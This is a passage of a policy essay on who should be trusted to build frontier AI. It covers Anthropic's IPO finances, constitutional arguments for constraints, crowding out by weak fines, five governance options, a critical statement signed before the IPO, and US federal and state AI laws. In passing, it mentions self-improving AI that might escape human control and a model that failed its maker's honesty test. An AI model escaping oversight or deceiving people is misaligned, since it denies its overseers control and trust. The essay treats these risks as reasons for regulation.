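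The company can afford a short delay, but an indefinite halt would probably bankrupt it unless its suppliers released it from their contracts. According to the German report *Anthropic-IPO*, about $452 billion of its commitments to suppliers falls due by the end of 2030. Its reserves and the roughly $120 billion from its share sales, including the shares sold under the banks' option, come to at most about $250 billion. It must therefore earn or borrow at least another $200 billion for these contracts alone, besides paying its staff.

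The argument also assumes that investors will refuse to fund a company that might put safety first. When Anthropic began the process of going public, Axios expected that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, yet they paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 it first asked for. Either they were willing to accept the restriction or they didn't believe it would cost them much. If they didn't believe it, the real test will come when a safety decision seriously reduces the company's revenue.

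Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic's computing, each own more than $100 billion of its stock, though the shares they hold as business partners carry no votes. They can still pressure Anthropic by refusing new contracts or future investment, much as Microsoft pressured OpenAI by threatening it with the loss of its staff. But doing so would hurt a company that they partly own and that has promised each of them about $110 billion for computing.

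Not all the other labs depend on outside investors. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, and the people who control them can accept lower returns for years. Musk and Zuckerberg have more freedom to ignore profit than OpenAI's directors do. They could use that freedom to delay a dangerous model, or to pursue a project that a profit-maximising company would reject as too risky.

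## Deciding who should be trusted to build frontier systems

Musk and Zuckerberg can ignore investors more easily than most lab leaders can, so the rest of us depend more on what they happen to want. One response is to look for better people and let them build the most powerful systems, as a patient chooses a surgeon mostly by their record. Another is to set up rules and inspections that limit the damage no matter who is in charge. Banks do this when they count every cashier's drawer at closing time, even when the cashier has been honest for thirty years.

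A person of good character will take care even where no rule applies, but we have to find that person first. A reasonable observer would be unsure about all five labs after the decisions of 2026. We can impose constraints without knowing anyone's motives, but someone has to design them well and enforce them.

### Hume's knaves and Madison's angels

Hume gave the classic argument for constraints in "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741). Anyone who designs a government, he wrote, should suppose every man to be "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. He didn't think this was true of most people, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. In private life, concern for their reputation keeps most of them honest. But a member of a party knows that his own side will approve of whatever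 helps it, so he soon stops caring what his opponents think.

An engineer whose colleagues all believe the company must win will be praised for helping it win, even in ways that would horrify an outsider. A lab full of decent people can therefore do things that few of them would do alone, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a lab by the character of its staff.

James Madison made a similar argument when he defended the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist No. 51* (1788). He wrote that if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. His solution was to give each branch the power to resist the others and a selfish reason to do so. By the same logic, an embedded evaluator should gain something from finding faults. An evaluator who needs the lab's permission to come back has a reason to overlook them.

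Madison's argument applies to regulators too, since an agency that can block a dangerous model can also block a model because its maker has annoyed the president. But Madison relied on virtue as well as distrust. In *Federalist No. 55*, he wrote that a republic needs more virtue in its people than any other form of government does.

### When rules make people behave worse

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the economist Bruno Frey objected that if a law treats people as knaves, they may stop acting on the better motives they had before. Economists call this crowding out.

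Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) gives the best-known example. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals roughly doubled at those six centres and hardly changed at the other four, which charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in force.

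Perhaps the parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine let them feel they had paid for the extra time. Or perhaps they had feared that the centre would do something drastic, and learned from the fine that it wouldn't. On either explanation, it mattered that the fine was small. Parents paid about 1,400 shekels a month for day care, and the fine for being late once was only 0.7% of that amount. A fine of 500 shekels would probably have made them arrive on time, so the study is evidence against weak penalties more than against penalties in general.

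The warning applies to California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. A lab might come to see such a fine as the price of skipping a test, although breaking the law would also bring bad publicity and help anyone who sued.

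Laws can also crowd out good conduct. If the state can punish a company for breaking its published safety framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic did write a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, as Nathan Calvin complained. It also kept its stronger voluntary policy, but an inspector would be enforcing the weaker document.

In the earlier example of the sincere and commercial labs, a government that picked one at random faced about 41 points of expected harm. If a law with real inspections raises the commercial lab's chance of taking care from 30% to 70% and the sincere lab's stays at 80%, the average harm falls to about 23 points. If crowding out leads the sincere lab to do only what the law demands, and its chance also becomes 70%, the average is 27. Crowding out would cancel the law's benefit only if it cut the sincere lab's chance of taking care in half,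 to 40%.

Even well-enforced rules leave many decisions to the people who carry them out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said people needed to look beyond new rules and laws to the labs' culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture is essential, because people determined to get around a rule usually can. Laws can't give a company a good culture, but we can protect employees who report dangers and penalize companies that ignore their warnings.

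### Five possible builders

Choosing who builds frontier AI also means choosing who oversees the builder and how much power it will have. Nobody has yet tried to build frontier AI through an international body, or to stop everyone from building it, so parts of this table are guesses.

| Builder | Competence | Incentives | Accountability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most careful private lab | High, but without a proven way to control very capable systems | Staff and owners gain from speed | Its own board, customers and courts | High if it gets far ahead |
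| Any private lab under binding law | Equally high, if inspectors can keep up | Penalties and blocked releases offset some of the gain from speed | Regulators, courts and legislators | Spread over several labs |
| A state project | Good at security, but needs the labs' engineers | Military advantage | Legislators and courts, which secrecy weakens | Very high |
| An international body | Unknown | No shareholders, but members may want an advantage | Member governments | Very high, unless members can check one another |
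| No one for now | Needed only to detect cheating | Every country is tempted to cheat | Inspectors of chips and data centres | Low over AI, high over chips |

Amodei makes the case for trusting the most careful private lab. In his September essay, he argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a lab to show that it can build carefully, succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety.

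Even if we could tell which lab was the most careful, it might not stay that way. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each. People with that much money at stake can still do the right thing, but a long delay would cost them far more than it would have a few years ago. And if the lab got far enough ahead, customers and courts might not be able to restrain it.

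**Any private lab under binding law.** Amodei, also a prominent advocate of this option, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). An airline can't fly a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

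Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and which regulates them under government supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reviews under his proposal would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A better objection is that AI inspectors, unlike aircraft inspectors, often don't know what to look for. Even the FAA let Boeing do much of the certification work on its 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure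 to rely on the labs, because they have most of the experts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence. He thought no start-up could keep it safe from foreign spies, and that a public chain of command was better than leaving the decisions to a chief executive.

But a state project would put the most powerful AI in the same hands as the police and the army. In his June essay, Amodei worried that a fully automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse the Department of Defense's terms, but the department's own engineers would find it much harder to refuse an order. A rival government might also attack the project before it succeeded, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang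 warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

**An international body.** Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed that a single consortium of countries have the sole right to build general AI, with limits on everyone else's computing. This would end the race between companies, and between any countries that joined. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, calls such plans a power grab by people who accuse Anthropic of the same thing. The worry is fair for any body with a monopoly, even one without shareholders. The plan would also need rival powers to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic research, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and both countries built large arsenals.

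Altman's proposal for an international forum is less ambitious. Axios describes it as a US-led counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The forum would certify countries and companies and let them use frontier models if they followed its standards, but private labs would still build the models.

Nate Soares thinks no one should be trusted to build frontier systems for now. He wants the United States and China to supervise the most advanced chips so that no company or country can go ahead alone. He compares the race to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should brake before they argue about the exact odds of going over. Some people inside the labs share some of his concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Davis, *The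 Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*).

Dossier objects that a halt would hand the future to China. This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but Soares wants China included. Another problem is that inspectors would need broad powers over chips and research, perhaps for decades. Amodei thinks extra time is useful only if researchers have something to learn from. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers could spend a halt studying existing models, so his argument supports a pause at today's level better than it supports steady progress.

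Whether regulating labs amounts to halting them depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. If a lab had to prove that its system was safe before building it, and nobody knew how to do that for superintelligence, an honest regulator would refuse every application. The law would then halt development until someone found a method. If the government instead had to prove that a system was dangerous, and nobody knew how to do that either, every lab could go ahead.

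### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused the company of warning that self-improving AI might escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

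Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares and Mikhail Samin signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

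They had very different reasons. The physicist Max Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI but boast about it to investors (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, sees a danger in any company that convinces itself that its own dominance is good for everyone. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon, whose worry is almost the opposite of Tegmark's, thinks Anthropic might use regulation to force safety requirements on its competitors.

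Some signatories also had interests of their own. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, helped found xAI, though he left in 2025. The head of the Authors Guild also signed, and the guild's members are in dispute with AI companies over the use of books in training. Their charges could still be true, and we can judge them separately from the signatories' motives, as we did with the labs' precautions. But a long list of names is weaker evidence when the people on it disagree about what is wrong.

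The list may also understate support. Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups agreed privately but feared losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic. If he is right, some of the people best placed to judge the company can't do so freely. The AI developer Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic seeks power but declined to sign because he found the wording too strong.

Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply came the next morning, when Amodei said at the Nasdaq exchange that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The same day, he compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that he suggested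 the company drive at only 90, which would still be 50% faster than before.

Anthropic had answered some of the criticism earlier. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October, Amodei answered Calvin by pointing to the race to the top, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) recounts. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had also denied that the new safety policy changed the company's direction.

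The first charge is largely true. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that Anthropic's own prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to stop, but it published the new policy and its reasons for the change, so "quietly" fits the leaked bill better. The conclusion that Anthropic is not safe would probably apply to every frontier lab. Someone choosing among them needs to know whether Anthropic is safer than the others, which this conclusion doesn't establish.

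### Bootleggers and Baptists

The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge because a company can want a rule for good and bad reasons at once. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the general pattern in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because legal shops had to close.

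In AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists, who support regulation on principle. Critics say the big labs are the bootleggers, who benefit from it because they can afford rules that would ruin a smaller company. If audits cost $50 million a year, for example, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a rival with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) accuses Anthropic of rigging the industry's rules in its own favour. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

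Open-weight models are the hardest case. In July 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and hundreds of other companies signed a letter asking for a permissive policy towards them, but Anthropic refused to sign. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* describes the refusal as an attempt to control the technology. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category, but he wants mandatory safety tests and action against distillation, in which a developer uses one company's model to train another. The tests would address a real danger, but the rules on distillation would also protect Anthropic's sales.

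The labs answer the charge of regulatory capture by asking for rules that apply only to themselves. OpenAI urged Congress to cover the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and leave start-ups alone. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. Such an exemption removes most of the burden on a new company, but only until it nears the frontier and would start to compete with the labs that helped write the law.

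Opponents of regulation have interests too, so we can't avoid self-interest by listening only to them. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in many AI companies, used Yandle's story in 2023 to argue that some AI executives wanted regulation to protect them from competition. His firm's lobbying network later opposed an Illinois law that applies only to the largest developers.

### When a self-serving rule is still a good one

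A rule is better judged by what it does than by who profits from it. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Sunday ban, but it may still have reduced drinking. In the 1980s, DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on them, and it expected to sell substitutes. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, greatly reduced CFC production, and the ozone layer is recovering.

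A similar alliance can also produce a bad rule. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), described how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both supported a law that led regulators to require costly filters on new coal power stations, even those that burned cleaner western coal. The eastern producers kept their customers, but the country paid far more than necessary for cleaner air.

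We can therefore check a bill for provisions that someone who cared only about safety would have left out. CAIS accuses Anthropic of supporting rules it already follows while resisting those that would restrict its plans. The record on California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is mixed. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm approval, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI.

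CAIS also says Anthropic resisted New York's RAISE Act, but Amodei says the company helped pass it. Both could be right if Anthropic first lobbied to weaken the bill and then supported the weaker version. We can learn little from a company's final position unless we also know what it asked for in private.

### What the companies asked Congress for

In June, Amodei proposed an agency like the FAA, which can keep a plane on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe. The draft bill that leaked in October would have reversed the burden of proof by requiring the government to convince a court before it could stop a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let the government, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, act against a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. That aim is sensible, but requiring the government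 to go to court first would be a poor way to regulate aviation.

Cimino also defended the plan to override some state laws. He said Congress should do this only if it passed a very strong national standard, and that the draft kept state rules on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. He thought it was better than a competing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and worse in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

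The laws Amodei proposed on 30 November would restrict Anthropic much more, because they would let states go further than Congress and impose the 60-to-90-day wait on every frontier lab. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into a bill. That could explain why the draft had no waiting period, but not why it made dangerous models so hard to block. The November proposals are better evidence of what Anthropic will accept in public. We'll learn more from the next draft it sends to Congress.

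On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. This was bolder in principle, since a cap on capability would do more than a waiting period to prevent a loss of control. But a legislator could turn Amodei's 60-day waiting period into a law within a week. OpenAI gave no details of its cap, so a legislator would have to draft that law from nothing.

OpenAI had been more specific in June, in a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, has analysed. It proposed a "reverse federalism" that would turn the main state laws into a national framework. Two members of Congress have also drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the bill would give a federal AI centre $100 million a year to run a system of independent audits. If that centre hired its own experts, it would depend less on the companies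 for advice and be harder for them to capture.

### The accord and the state laws

Congress is still debating these proposals, but on 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with all five labs or their parent companies and the chip maker Nvidia. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that each company is to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that cared only about profit would readily sign it, because the company could ignore any parts that proved expensive. The accord might still help if an auditor found a serious fault and made it public.

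California, New York and Illinois have passed laws governing large AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check that the largest developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests they didn't expect it to be a heavy burden.

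The Illinois audits should make it harder for a lab to announce a test and then skip it. But the auditors check each lab against a policy the lab wrote itself, so a lab that promised a great deal and missed one deadline might fail an audit that it would have passed by promising little and doing it. An auditor could have caught xAI releasing a model that failed the company's own honesty test, but could not have objected that the test was too lax.

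The laws' sponsors know the problem isn't solved. In September, they called the summer's break-ins a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). According to the California State Senate, they have also written to the labs asking for an agreement that outsiders would verify. It would take effect at once and wouldn't replace any law. Unlike the White House accord, it is meant to stop the companies from racing on while governments catch up.
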